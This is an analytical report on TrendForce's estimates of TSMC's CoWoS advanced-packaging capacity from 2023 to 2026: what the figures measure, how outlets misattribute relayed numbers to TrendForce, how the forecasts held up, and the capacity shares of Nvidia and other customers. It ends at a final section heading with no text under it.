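# TrendForce's estimates of TSMC CoWoS capacity and its allocation among AI chip customers

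## What CoWoS capacity measures, and which figures are TrendForce's own

CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) is a packaging process that joins an AI accelerator's processor dies to their memory. It belongs to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and most other designers of AI hardware. Since 2023, TSMC has not had enough CoWoS capacity to meet demand, so that capacity partly determines how many accelerators the world can build in a year. TSMC does not publish its capacity, so investors, journalists and researchers rely on outside estimates. Many of these are attributed to TrendForce, a market research firm founded in Taipei in 2000. Some come from TrendForce's analysts, but others come from Taiwanese newspapers, brokers and unnamed suppliers, and reached English-speaking readers through a news service that TrendForce also runs.

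### The process and its variants

A finished accelerator is a package of several chips. One or more processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, sit next to stacks of DRAM chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's H100 has up to 80 GB of HBM. The dies and memory exchange data over far more wires than an ordinary circuit board could hold, so they share an interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring. The interposer sits on a substrate, which connects the package to the server's board.

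TrendForce's *Major CSPs Aggressively Constructing AI Servers and Boosting Demand for AI Chips* (2023) divides CoWoS packaging into two stages, CoW and oS. In the first, chip on wafer, TSMC bonds the dies and memory stacks onto a wafer that holds many interposers. In the original silicon version, TSMC then thins the wafer to expose the vertical connections running through it, adds solder bumps and cuts the wafer into separate assemblies, according to WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)*. In the second stage, on substrate, each assembly goes onto its own substrate. Because the first stage handles whole wafers, the industry counts capacity in 300 mm wafers per month, so "40K" means 40,000 wafers per month.

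CoWoS has three variants, which differ in their interposers. According to TSMC's *CoWoS*, the oldest, CoWoS-S, has been in production since 2012 and uses a single piece of silicon of up to about 2,700 mm². That is 3.3 times the reticle, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. CoWoS-R, in volume production since 2023, replaces the silicon with polymer and copper. Its wiring is coarser, but the layer is flexible and puts less strain on the joints. CoWoS-L, in volume production since 2024, embeds small silicon bridges in a moulded layer. This puts the finest wiring only where dies need it and allows larger packages than a one-piece interposer can support. Nvidia's Blackwell generation uses CoWoS-L.

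The number of packages that a given "wafers per month" figure represents therefore depends on the size of the interposers. A 300 mm wafer has a surface of about 70,700 mm², so even with no waste at the round edge it yields at most 26 interposers of the largest CoWoS-S size. Packages have since grown. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) reports TSMC's statement that packages of 5.5 reticles are in volume production and that TSMC expects to pass 14 reticles by 2029. At 5.5 reticles, a wafer yields at most 15 interposers. Wafer capacity would have to rise by some 70% to keep the number of packages level, though each package would hold more silicon.

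A single total also combines production lines that are not fully interchangeable. In TSMC's *Q2 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024), an analyst asked whether the move from CoWoS-S to the newer variants would ease the shortage. C.C. Wei, the chairman and chief executive, answered "yes and no" because some tools serve every version while others serve only one. He said his talk of doubling capacity referred to the sum of all versions, and he declined to give the split because it would reveal his customers' demand. The trade site SemiMedia relayed a forecast from DIGITIMES Research, the analysis arm of a Taiwanese technology publisher, that put the split at 54.6% for CoWoS-L, 38.5% for CoWoS-S and 6.9% for CoWoS-R.

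### Year-end capacity, annual output and demand

Most headline figures are year-end rates, meaning the number of wafers TSMC could process per month by December. When capacity is growing fast, multiplying that rate by twelve greatly overstates the year's total. For example, if the monthly rate rises steadily from 37,500 wafers at the end of one year to 75,000 at the end of the next, multiplying the year-end rate by twelve gives 900,000 wafers, but TSMC could process only about 675,000 over those twelve months.

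Forecasts that seem to clash often differ only in whether they give a monthly rate or an annual total. The market research firm IDC (2024) described TSMC's target as 330,000 wafers in 2024 and 660,000 in 2025. The 2025 target averages 55,000 a month, which is close to the worked example above, though it sounds much lower than the 75,000 a month that circulated for that year. SemiMedia also relayed a forecast from Citi analysts that gave both measures, with 90,000 to 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and perhaps 700,000 for the year. The two measures can also grow at different rates. In Citi's forecast, the monthly rate more than doubles from 30,000–40,000, while the annual total nearly doubles.

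Capacity is the maximum possible output, and actual output is lower when tools stand idle or packages fail. In a shortage, demand exceeds capacity. DIGITIMES forecast that worldwide demand for CoWoS and similar packaging would grow by 113% in 2025. The same article put TSMC's capacity at more than 65,000 wafers a month by the fourth quarter, with another 17,000 from the outside packaging companies Amkor and ASE combined. The growth rate shouldn't be applied to the 65,000 figure, because it describes demand across the whole industry rather than TSMC's capacity.

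Demand figures are also biased upward, because customers who fear a shortage have reason to ask for a lot. Wei made this point about TSMC's business in general on the July 2026 earnings call (TSMC, 2026). He said he believed that every customer told him the truth about its needs, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth."

TrendForce's wording sometimes blurs the distinction between the CoWoS capacity customers want and the capacity TSMC can deliver. *Demand for NVIDIA's Blackwell Platform Expected to Boost TSMC's CoWoS Total Capacity*, a release of April 2024, says Blackwell would lead TSMC to raise its "total CoWoS capacity needs", which describes demand. The next sentence gives a monthly capacity of nearly 40K by the end of the year, which describes supply. The 40K is best read as a year-end rate, since the release presents it that way.

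### What TSMC itself discloses

TSMC's executives often discuss CoWoS, but they describe it in ratios and general terms. In July 2024 Wei said that capacity had more than doubled within a year and that he wanted to at least double it again. When a JPMorgan analyst asked for the 2026 plan in TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), Wei replied, "The real number, we probably update you next year." By July 2026 he described packaging as so tight that "it limits my customers' growth".

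TSMC's financial disclosures are a little more concrete. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Wendell Huang said advanced packaging was about 8% of revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, and he expected a share in the low teens for 2026. But advanced packaging includes more than CoWoS, and converting revenue into wafers requires a price per wafer, which TSMC does not give. Readers can use TSMC's statements to reject a forecast that has the direction wrong, but not to determine whether the figure for a given December was 65,000 or 75,000, because a doubling gives no total without a starting figure. The research group Epoch AI, which models the supply of AI chips, relies on outside benchmarks for this reason.

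Outsiders do have some evidence for their estimates, however. To package more wafers, a company has to order machines a year or more ahead, take over buildings and hand some work to partners, and other firms learn part of the plan at each step.

### TrendForce's three channels

TrendForce began as DRAMeXchange, a service for the memory market, and now has more than 200 staff covering semiconductors, displays, LEDs, energy and telecommunications. It added a news platform in 2023, the year CoWoS became a mainstream topic. Its CoWoS figures reach the public in three ways.

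TrendForce publishes its analysts' findings in free research releases. Their headlines usually end in "Says TrendForce", and wire services such as Business Wire carry them. A release normally contains one or two capacity figures, such as the June 2023 projection of 12,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, along with commentary on chips and memory.

TrendForce keeps the detail in its paid reports. TrendForce's *CoWoS Expected at Twofold Growth in 2025 from Demand of Blackwell* (2025) is five pages long and sells for 2,000, presumably US dollars, though TrendForce lists no currency. In the free summary, TrendForce forecasts that capacity will double in 2025, that Blackwell will take the largest share and that CoWoS-L will exceed 50%, but it gives no wafer count. Another page offers the same report as part of TrendForce's AI Server Package, at 45,000 US dollars, with a preview that ends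 after the words "TSMC came to a total CoWoS capacity of". The listing for a March 2025 report, TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Capacity Will Continuously Adjust to Meet Actual Demand* (2025), prices the package at 40,000 dollars, and its preview ends just as early.

For that price, a subscriber gets a bulletin every two weeks and a report and spreadsheet every quarter, according to TrendForce's *Membership Plans*. TrendForce sells separate packages on HBM and the chip foundries. It also sells a newsletter. Anyone can read the explanation of CoWoS in the August 2026 issue on advanced packaging, but only paying readers can see the major customers' shares of capacity. For everyone else, the free releases and short summaries are the only direct evidence of what TrendForce's analysts think.

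Most of the confusion starts with the third channel, TrendForce News, which is free and publishes frequently. Its editors summarise reports from other outlets. The articles carry a notice at the top that the service "operates independently from our research team", and a line at the bottom naming the outlet behind the story. The notice means that the analysts did not produce a figure, not that they disagree with it.

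### Two relayed figures and their misattribution

On 2 January 2025 the news service published TrendForce's *TSMC Set to Expand CoWoS Capacity to Record 75,000 Wafers in 2025* (2025). The 75,000 figure came from Economic Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, which cited unnamed industry sources. These sources counted the plant TSMC had bought from the display maker Innolux as well as facilities in Taichung, and expected the total to be nearly double the 2024 level. The scope of the figure is unsettled, because the same article says the combined monthly total could exceed 75,000 with ASE and Amkor included.

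TrendForce's own CoWoS report, which is missing the wafer count, is dated five days later. Both texts describe capacity doubling in 2025 and appear on TrendForce's website, so it is easy to merge them into "TrendForce forecasts 75,000 wafers". The report's public pages don't support that claim. A fair citation would attribute the figure to Economic Daily News and its industry sources, and mention TrendForce News only as the place where it appeared in English.

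TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (21 October 2024) summarised an article by the Taiwanese financial outlet MoneyDJ, which cited supply-chain sources. Those sources expected capacity of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025. They initially expected 100,000 to 120,000 in 2026, but thought 140,000 to 150,000 possible after TSMC sent equipment makers its machine requirements and placed orders.

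*TSMC CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient*, posted on the hardware site TechPowerUp by an editor, btarunr, reprinted the text and added TrendForce's name to the headline. The body still mentions MoneyDJ but omits the notice about the independent news service and the closing line on the source. The estimate came from anonymous suppliers, but these changes presented it as a TrendForce forecast. TechSpot presented the same numbers as TSMC's own guidance, writing that "the company expects" 35,000 to 40,000 wafers by the end of the year.

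Misattributing relayed figures to TrendForce matters because the figures disagree with one another. In December 2024, less than eight weeks after the MoneyDJ item, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) relayed a Commercial Times report that capacity would reach 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. A reader who took both figures for TrendForce forecasts would wrongly conclude that the firm had cut its forecast for 2026 by 40% within two months, when its editors had only summarised two newspapers with different sources. TrendForce was still relaying outside figures in April 2026, when its *TSMC Says CoWoS Offers Industry's Largest Packaging Amid Intel EMIB Rivalry* (2026) gave a range of 115,000 to 140,000 wafers a month from TechNews, which cited institutional investors.

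### What TrendForce reveals about its method

The March 2025 report listing attributes its findings to TrendForce's "latest supply chain survey". TrendForce's *About Us* gives the fullest public account of how it conducts such surveys, in a few sentences. According to this account, analysts collect first-hand data from equipment brands, contract manufacturers and leading suppliers, focusing on fundamentals such as production capacity and fabrication technology. They combine their findings with "relevant data from secondary sources" to build analytical models. The account covers all the firm's research, from solar modules to television panels, and includes nothing specific to CoWoS.

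TrendForce does not say which companies it asks about packaging, how many it asks, or how it weighs a supplier's account against a customer's. The wafer counts in its 2023 and 2024 releases are single numbers with no error range. TrendForce also mentions using secondary sources, and it is unclear how far the research team's figures rest on the same press and broker reports that its news service relays. Agreement between a TrendForce release and a Taiwanese newspaper is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the two were known to be independent. TrendForce publishes no record of how accurate its forecasts have been, so an outsider has to build one by comparing successive releases with each other and with later evidence.

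## TrendForce's capacity forecasts from 2023 to 2026, and how they held up

Between June 2023 and April 2026, TrendForce published six free forecasts of total CoWoS capacity or demand. Only the first two give wafer counts. The later ones give growth rates, for example the May 2024 release *Blackwell Shipments Imminent, Total CoWoS Capacity Expected to Surge by Over 70%* and *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026). The right-hand column below converts these rates to wafer counts by applying them to a chosen starting level.

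| Forecast | TrendForce's wording | Implied wafers per month at TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, June 2023 | CoWoS capacity "projected to hit 12K by the end of 2023"; advanced packaging capacity to grow 30–40% in 2024 | 12K at end-2023; about 16K at end-2024 |
| TrendForce, April 2024 | "nearly 40K" by the end of the year, up 150%; planned 2025 total "could nearly double" | 40K at end-2024; just under 80K at end-2025 |
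| TrendForce, May 2024 | Total capacity to grow by 150% in 2024 and "by over 70% in 2025" | At least 68K at end-2025 |
| TrendForce, January 2025 | "CoWoS capacity will double in 2025" | About 80K at end-2025, if 2024 ended at 40K |
| TrendForce, March 2025 | "2025 CoWoS total demand is projected to double" | None, since this is demand |
| TrendForce, April 2026 | TSMC plans to expand CoWoS capacity "by over 60% by 2027" | Roughly 190K–210K at end-2027, if 2026 ends at 120K–130K |

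None of these gives a wafer count for 2026, although TrendForce sells one. According to its contents list, TrendForce's *2026 Global AI Packaging*, a seven-page report priced at 2,000 US dollars, covers the major suppliers' capacity from the first quarter of 2025 to the last quarter of 2026.

Two other free TrendForce releases come close to filling the gap. *AI Deployment and Supply Chain Recovery from High Inventory Levels* (September 2024) predicted that chip foundries' revenue from 2.5D packaging, the family of side-by-side methods that includes CoWoS, would grow by more than 120% in 2025. But that figure covers Samsung and Intel as well as TSMC, and revenue can outgrow capacity when prices rise or customers move to more expensive versions. *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025) described a CoWoS shortage and cloud companies' growing interest in EMIB, Intel's rival process,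 but did not estimate capacity.

### The first forecast and its revision

TrendForce's largest revision came between June 2023 and April 2024. If 40,000 wafers a month was a 150% increase, capacity at the end of 2023 was 16,000 (40,000 divided by 2.5), a third above the 12,000 TrendForce had forecast in June. TrendForce's actual figure may be slightly lower, because the release gives "nearly" 40K in the text and "over" 150% in the headline. An outside series in Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, posted around the end of 2024, puts the 2023 level at 13,000 to 16,000.

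The forecast growth rate changed even more than the starting level. Growth of 30–40% on a base of 12,000 gives about 16,000 wafers a month for the end of 2024, so the April 2024 figure was about two and a half times higher. The higher starting level accounts for a factor of 1.3 and the faster growth for a factor of nearly 1.9. However, the 30–40% forecast covered advanced packaging in general, which is broader than TSMC's CoWoS, and TrendForce made it conditional on "the readiness of related equipment".

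The timing of TSMC's equipment orders explains much of the miss. In March 2024 TrendForce (2024) relayed a MoneyDJ report whose sources said that TSMC had resumed ordering CoWoS machines in April 2023 and ordered more in June and October. TrendForce's forecast is dated 21 June 2023, so its analysts could have known about the April orders and perhaps the June ones, but not the October ones. TrendForce's *CoWoS Capacity Shortage Challenges AI Chip Demand* (2024) reports that TSMC announced a plan to double capacity on its July 2023 earnings call. Within weeks of the forecast, TSMC's own target therefore exceeded the 30–40% growth that TrendForce had predicted.

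Orders kept rising through the autumn. In November 2023, TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS Demand Surges from NVIDIA, Apple, AMD, Broadcom, Marvell* (2023) relayed a report that five large customers wanted more capacity and that TSMC would now expand monthly capacity by 120% in 2024 instead of 100%. Five months later, TrendForce's analysts put the 2024 increase at 150%.

MoneyDJ's sources also said that machines TSMC ordered in March 2024 would arrive in the fourth quarter, roughly seven to nine months later. An analyst who counts orders can therefore forecast capacity less than a year ahead. For longer forecasts, the analyst has to guess what TSMC will order next, and TSMC mostly ordered more from 2023 to 2026.

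An analyst in 2023 also had good reasons for caution, since TSMC needed equipment and materials as well as orders to produce more wafers. TrendForce relayed J.P. Morgan's view that interposers caused the shortage, because making the vertical connections through the silicon is complex and needs high-precision machines with long lead times. Materials were another limit. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Boosts CoWoS Production 20% to Meet Surging Demand* noted that TSMC could expand only as fast as it could persuade its suppliers to expand too.

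New buildings looked likely to take even longer. The NT$90 billion.packaging plant that TSMC announced for the Tongluo Science Park in July 2023 was not due to start mass production until mid-2027. If that timetable was typical, TSMC would add little floor space before then. TSMC got around the problem partly by buying the Innolux display plant. According to a newspaper report that TrendForce relayed, TSMC had also cut the time to build a CoWoS facility from 3–5 years to 1.5–2 years by January 2025.

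### The 2025 forecasts and the overbooking episode

In the spring of 2024, TrendForce made two different forecasts for 2025, a month apart. In one it expected capacity to grow by "over 70%", and in the other it wrote that capacity "could" reach "nearly double". From a base of 40,000 wafers a month, growth of 70% gives 68,000 and a doubling gives 80,000. TrendForce did not explain the change. The forecasts are compatible as worded, since "over 70%" has no upper limit and the near-doubling was only a possibility.

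Both results assume that "total capacity" means the year-end monthly rate. This is more likely than the year's total output, because the May release repeats the 150% growth for 2024 that the April release had attached to a year-end rate. If it meant annual output, the forecasts would imply lower monthly rates at the end of 2025. A steady rise from 16,000 to 40,000 wafers a month during 2024 would let TSMC process about 336,000 wafers that year, close to IDC's 330,000. Growth of 70% in that total would require about 55,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, which is 13,000 fewer than under the year-end reading, and a doubling would require about 72,000.

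In January 2025, TrendForce settled on a forecast that TSMC's CoWoS capacity would double. Two months later, it attributed an adjustment in that capacity to earlier overbooking. By its account, customers had reserved more packaging than they would use and were withdrawing the surplus, but demand for chips had not fallen. TrendForce said cloud companies' server orders and TSMC's expansion plans were largely unchanged, though it named the rise of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and possible supply problems with Nvidia's GB server racks as risks to later demand.

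The free summary gives neither the size of the adjustment nor the customers responsible, so outsiders cannot test the explanation directly. It also refers to a doubling of demand, whereas the January forecast was for a doubling of capacity. Later evidence fits TrendForce's explanation that customers had overbooked. TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked, OSAT Partners Step up* (December 2025) relayed a current capacity of 75,000 to 80,000 wafers a month and said customers had booked all of CoWoS-L and CoWoS-S. However, a real dip in demand followed by new orders could have produced the same result, so the overbooking explanation is plausible but unproven.

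TrendForce's releases forecast capacity at the end of 2025 well, though the figures available to check them are also estimates. The relayed figure of 75,000 to 80,000 falls within the range the releases imply. *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), published in July on the Chinese financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网), gives a lower estimate from equipment makers of 70,000, which is also within that range. The same equipment makers put 2024 at only thirty-odd thousand, which would make TrendForce's "nearly 40K" slightly high.

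### What TSMC said about growth

A forecast based on TSMC's published growth rates would have been too low. In May 2024 the company said it would expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% a year until at least 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC More Ambitious on CoWoS Capacity Expansion, Targeting 60% CAGR by 2026* (2024). At 60% a year, capacity would grow from 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 66,000 at the end of 2026, a level TSMC appears to have passed a year early.

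TSMC later measured growth from 2022. In the January 2025 article that TrendForce relayed, Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, expected capacity to grow more than 50% a year from 2022 to 2026. By May 2026 TSMC was forecasting more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to a Reuters report cited in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). Over four years, capacity would multiply by about 5 at 50% annual growth and by about 10.5 at 80%.

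Each of TSMC's statements gives a minimum growth rate, so faster growth did not contradict them. They are useful mainly as a lower bound on capacity, and calculating it requires a starting level for 2022. Five years of 80% growth multiply capacity by about 19, so a forecast of 200,000 wafers a month for the end of 2027 would fit TSMC's statement if capacity at the end of 2022 was below about 10,600. That is believable, given that TrendForce expected 12,000 at the end of 2023.

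### Rival forecasts for the end of 2026

Forecasts of capacity at the end of 2026 rose by almost half in the six months after June 2025. In June, DIGITIMES expected TSMC to reach 88,000 wafers a month, only 26% more than a year earlier, because it thought shipments of Nvidia's high-end GPUs would slow. It also expected US export restrictions to cut accelerator sales to China sharply. It considered a shortage in 2026 relatively unlikely because TSMC, Amkor and the Chinese firm SJ Semiconductor were all expanding.

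The shortage continued. By December 2025, DIGITIMES's capacity figure had reached 127,000. That month, *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* (Chen and Chen, 2025) cited equipment suppliers on the expansion. In January, TMTPost's *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* (2026) relayed a report that TSMC was raising its targets after urgent orders from Google and other customers, and would add a second plant at the former Innolux site.

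Other estimates followed. IDC's Zeng (2026), in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, put TSMC's new target at 125,000. TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reported that the brokerage Mizuho raised its forecast in July, citing demand for server processors. In September, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) relayed another TechNews estimate.

| Date | Source | Wafers per month at TSMC, end-2026 |
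|---|---|---|
| Around end-2024 | Nenni | 90K–110K |
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | 88K |
| December 2025 | DIGITIMES | 127K |
| March 2026 | Zeng, IDC | 125K |
| June 2026 | Investors in Economic Daily News, relayed by TrendForce News | 120K–140K |
| July 2026 | Mizuho, via TechNews | 140K, up from 120K |
| July 2026 | Equipment makers, via 东方财富网 | Over 130K, against an original plan of 110K |
| September 2026 | TechNews, via AsiaAI.FYI | About 130K |

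The June 2026 range of 120,000 to 140,000 comes from investors, not TrendForce. It is easy to mistake for TrendForce's own forecast because the next sentence in the news article begins "TrendForce expects", but that sentence is about the shortage easing in 2027.

The annual totals for 2026 vary more widely. In June 2025, DIGITIMES forecast 1.313 million wafers for the whole industry, of which 28% was similar packaging from other companies. That leaves about 945,000 if the rest was TSMC's. An undated report listing from IDC gives TSMC 1.08 million, and investors cited in a 2026 article that TrendForce relayed expected about 1.3 million. The highest total best matches the recent monthly figures, because a steady rise from 78,000 to 140,000 wafers a month would give 1.3 million over the year.

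### Estimates for 2027

Most recent estimates put TSMC at around 200,000 wafers a month or more by the end of 2027. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported that figure from market talk in July. Equipment makers quoted on 东方财富网 called a target of about 200,000 low, and market optimists expected 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027. AsiaAI.FYI also gives 260,000, but for 2028.

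TrendForce does not name the base year for its growth forecast of "over 60% by 2027". The forecast fits these figures if growth is counted from an end-2026 level of 120,000 to 130,000, which gives 190,000 to 210,000. Counted from the end of 2025, it would give only 120,000 to 130,000, which nearly everyone else expects a year sooner. The first reading is much easier to reconcile with the other evidence.

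IDC's forecast of 1.47 million wafers for 2027 looks out of date. It averages 122,500 a month, below the 125,000 that IDC gave as TSMC's target in March 2026. The investors' figure of 2 million averages 167,000 a month. Capacity would average that if it rose from 135,000 to just under 200,000 a month during the year.

Even with more capacity, TrendForce's analysts expect the severe shortage of 2.5D packaging to ease only slightly by 2027, partly because customers are taking orders elsewhere. The investors in the June article were more optimistic, expecting the gap between supply and demand to shrink from about 20% to about 10% by the end of 2026. In July 2026, TSMC's C.C. Wei still called capacity extremely tight, according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Four weeks later, TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly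 Tops 99% Yield* (2026) relayed a statement by He, another TSMC executive, that supply was getting "very close" to demand. In November, DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecast that TSMC would package 85.8% of high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, even as ASE and Amkor expand.

Late equipment deliveries could still delay the 2027 expansion. In July, suppliers were waiting for TSMC to divide its orders among them. Lead times were at least seven to nine months, and the suppliers feared they would deliver late. Machines ordered after the spring of 2027 may arrive too late to add capacity by December.

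### Whether agreement counts as confirmation

Since December 2025, forecasts of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 have mostly fallen between 120,000 and 140,000. There are good reasons to think the forecasters did not reach these figures independently, so their agreement may not be strong evidence that the range is right.

DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) reports that early in 2026 TSMC gave its suppliers an estimate of the equipment it would need for all of 2027. Anyone who interviews those suppliers hears about the same plan. MoneyDJ and DIGITIMES both cite suppliers, and TrendForce also surveys the supply chain. In March 2024 MoneyDJ's sources expected capacity of over 40,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, and in April TrendForce published a figure of nearly 40,000. TrendForce's analysts may have asked the same equipment makers, read MoneyDJ, or reached the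 figure another way.

Some of the apparent agreement comes from outlets repeating DIGITIMES's reporting. The Eastmoney item and TMTPost's story about the raised targets both credit "Taiwan Electronic Times", a translation of DIGITIMES's Chinese name, so neither is an additional source.

The agreement is therefore decent evidence of what TSMC was planning in mid-2026, but weaker evidence of how many wafers it will process in December. Forecasters who share sources also share mistakes, so when TSMC raised its plan from 110,000 to more than 130,000, all the estimates based on the old plan became too low.

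Independent forecasts aren't necessarily accurate either. DIGITIMES's forecast of 88,000 relied on its own view of Nvidia's shipments, and it was less accurate than the supplier figures MoneyDJ had published eight months earlier, which started at 100,000 to 120,000 for 2026.

The best outside check comes from TSMC, which knows its actual capacity. In August 2026 He said that the company had nearly doubled CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years. Three full doublings from TrendForce's implied 16,000 at the end of 2023 would give 128,000 at the end of 2026. That supports the estimates' general path and rules out a figure like 88,000, but "nearly" is too vague to show whether 120,000 or 140,000 is closer.

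## Who gets the capacity: estimates for Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, AWS and others

By most estimates, Nvidia has used more than half of CoWoS capacity since 2024. Forecasters disagree about its exact share and about how much goes to Broadcom, AMD, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and smaller customers. TSMC doesn't publish the split and TrendForce sells its estimates, so most of the detailed figures in circulation come from investment banks.

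### What TrendForce has published

TrendForce's free releases give a CoWoS share only for Nvidia. In April 2024 TrendForce expected Nvidia's demand to take more than half of TSMC's planned capacity for 2025. A month later it wrote "nearly half". By March 2025 it put Nvidia at over 60%, but of total demand rather than capacity.

The drop between April and May 2024 may mean very little, since a change from 51% to 49% would fit both phrases. The later rise to over 60% is larger, and TrendForce had already given a reason to expect it. The processor in Nvidia's Blackwell B100 is twice the size of the H100's, so each GPU takes up more of a wafer. The later figure also measures demand rather than capacity, which could account for some of the rise.

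TrendForce gave no figure for AWS's CoWoS capacity. In March 2025 it called cloud companies' ASICs, the accelerators they design for their own use, a key source of CoWoS demand, and expected AWS to move from its Trainium2 chip to Trainium3 that year. The move seems to have come later. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts AWS's Trainium2 volumes at 210,000 chips in the first quarter of 2025, rising to 335,000 in the fourth. Morgan Stanley's *AI Supply Chain* (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026) dates the switch to 2026.

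By April 2026, TrendForce was explaining that Nvidia had done better than some other customers because it was among the first to see the shortage coming. It had secured CoWoS capacity, processor wafers, HBM, substrates and circuit boards in advance. Google also had strong demand but secured critical components late, and the resulting shortages limited its growth. A share of CoWoS capacity therefore doesn't guarantee output, because a company that has packaging but no substrates can't finish its chips.

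TrendForce provides its split of CoWoS capacity to paying readers of its August 2026 newsletter and does not appear to have published a full one for free. Two of its other estimates cover related markets. In October 2025, TrendForce (2025) estimated Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70%. Epoch AI also quotes a TrendForce breakdown of the 2025 HBM market by value, with Nvidia at 68%, AMD at 10%, Google at 9% and Amazon at 8%. These figures can't be used as CoWoS shares because chips differ in price and in how much memory they carry per wafer of packaging.

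### Estimates for 2025

SEMI Vision, a semiconductor newsletter, attributed 63% of 2025 demand to Nvidia, 13% to Broadcom, and 8% each to AMD and Marvell. Nenni credited the newsletter when he posted the numbers. A few days later, SemiMedia's *TSMC to expand monthly CoWoS capacity to 70,000 wafers in 2025* (2025) repeated them without naming SEMI Vision and began the next paragraph with what TrendForce "also predicted", which makes the numbers easy to mistake for TrendForce's. SemiMedia also miswrote "AWS + Alchip", which refers to the Taiwanese chip design company Alchip, as "AWS and AI chipmakers".

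The table compares SEMI Vision's forecast with two later estimates. Epoch AI estimated each company's wafer use from chip sales.

| Customer | SEMI Vision, via Nenni | Chan and colleagues, May 2026 | Epoch AI, after the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 63% | 62% | 58.5% |
| Broadcom | 13% | 12% | 13% (Google's chips only) |
| AMD | 8% | 9% | 8.6% |
| Marvell | 8% | 2% | Not separate |
| AWS, including Alchip | 3% | 9% | About 7% |

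Epoch AI's 7% for AWS is the result of subtracting the other three designers' 80% from the roughly 87% of capacity it assigns to all four. The first two columns show similar combined shares for Marvell and AWS, 11% in one and about 12% in the other, but split them very differently between the two companies. Marvell helps AWS develop Trainium, so SEMI Vision probably counted most Trainium wafers under Marvell, while Morgan Stanley counted them under Annapurna Labs, AWS's chip design unit.

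Epoch AI's estimates are the best available check on the forecasts for Nvidia. They put Nvidia's share at 53.4% in 2024 and 58.5% in 2025, compared with 54% and 62% from Chan and colleagues. Much of the 2025 difference comes from what each counts. Chan and colleagues give Nvidia 425,000 wafers, including 35,000 that went to Amkor. The remaining 390,000 at TSMC are within 4% of Epoch AI's 377,000. Epoch AI also calculates Nvidia's share of TSMC's capacity, including any that stood idle, while Chan and colleagues calculate its share of demand.

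Epoch AI's check is only partly independent, because it took some of its capacity benchmarks from the same Nenni post that included SEMI Vision's split. But it based its wafer counts for Nvidia on the company's revenue and inventories, which the supply-chain surveys do not use. TrendForce's estimate of "over 60%" for Nvidia looks about right as a share of demand and slightly high as a share of TSMC's capacity.

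### Forecasts of Nvidia's wafers in 2026

Estimates of Nvidia's CoWoS wafers for 2026 rose by almost half in less than a year. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to take 595,000 of 1 million wafers (SemiMedia, *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026*, 2025). UBS then estimated 678,000, an increase of almost 40% from 2025 (Zuhair, *NVIDIA’s CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*). That implies at least 485,000 wafers in 2025, well above Epoch AI's figure, so either UBS counted more broadly or its 2025 figure was too high.

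DIGITIMES gave a larger number in December 2025, in Chen and Chen's article on TSMC's expansion. The article is for subscribers, but Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026. Morgan Stanley's estimate in May 2026 was higher still, but the bank later lowered it, according to figures in *谁在抢CoWoS？*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

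| Date | Forecaster | Nvidia's wafers in 2026 | All customers | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Morgan Stanley, via SemiMedia | 595K | 1 million | 60% |
| Later in 2025 | UBS, via Zuhair | 678K | Not given | Not given |
| December 2025 | DIGITIMES, via Zuhair | 800K–850K | Not given | Over half |
| May 2026 | Morgan Stanley, in Chan and colleagues | 875K | 1.479 million | 59% |
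| Around August 2026 | Morgan Stanley, via Wallstreetcn | 780K | 1.384 million | 56% |

Nvidia's share hardly changed when its wafer count rose by 47%, because Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for the other customers at nearly the same rate. When the bank later cut its forecast, Nvidia's figure and the total both fell by 95,000 wafers, so the combined forecast for the other customers stayed the same.

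### Testing the DIGITIMES figure

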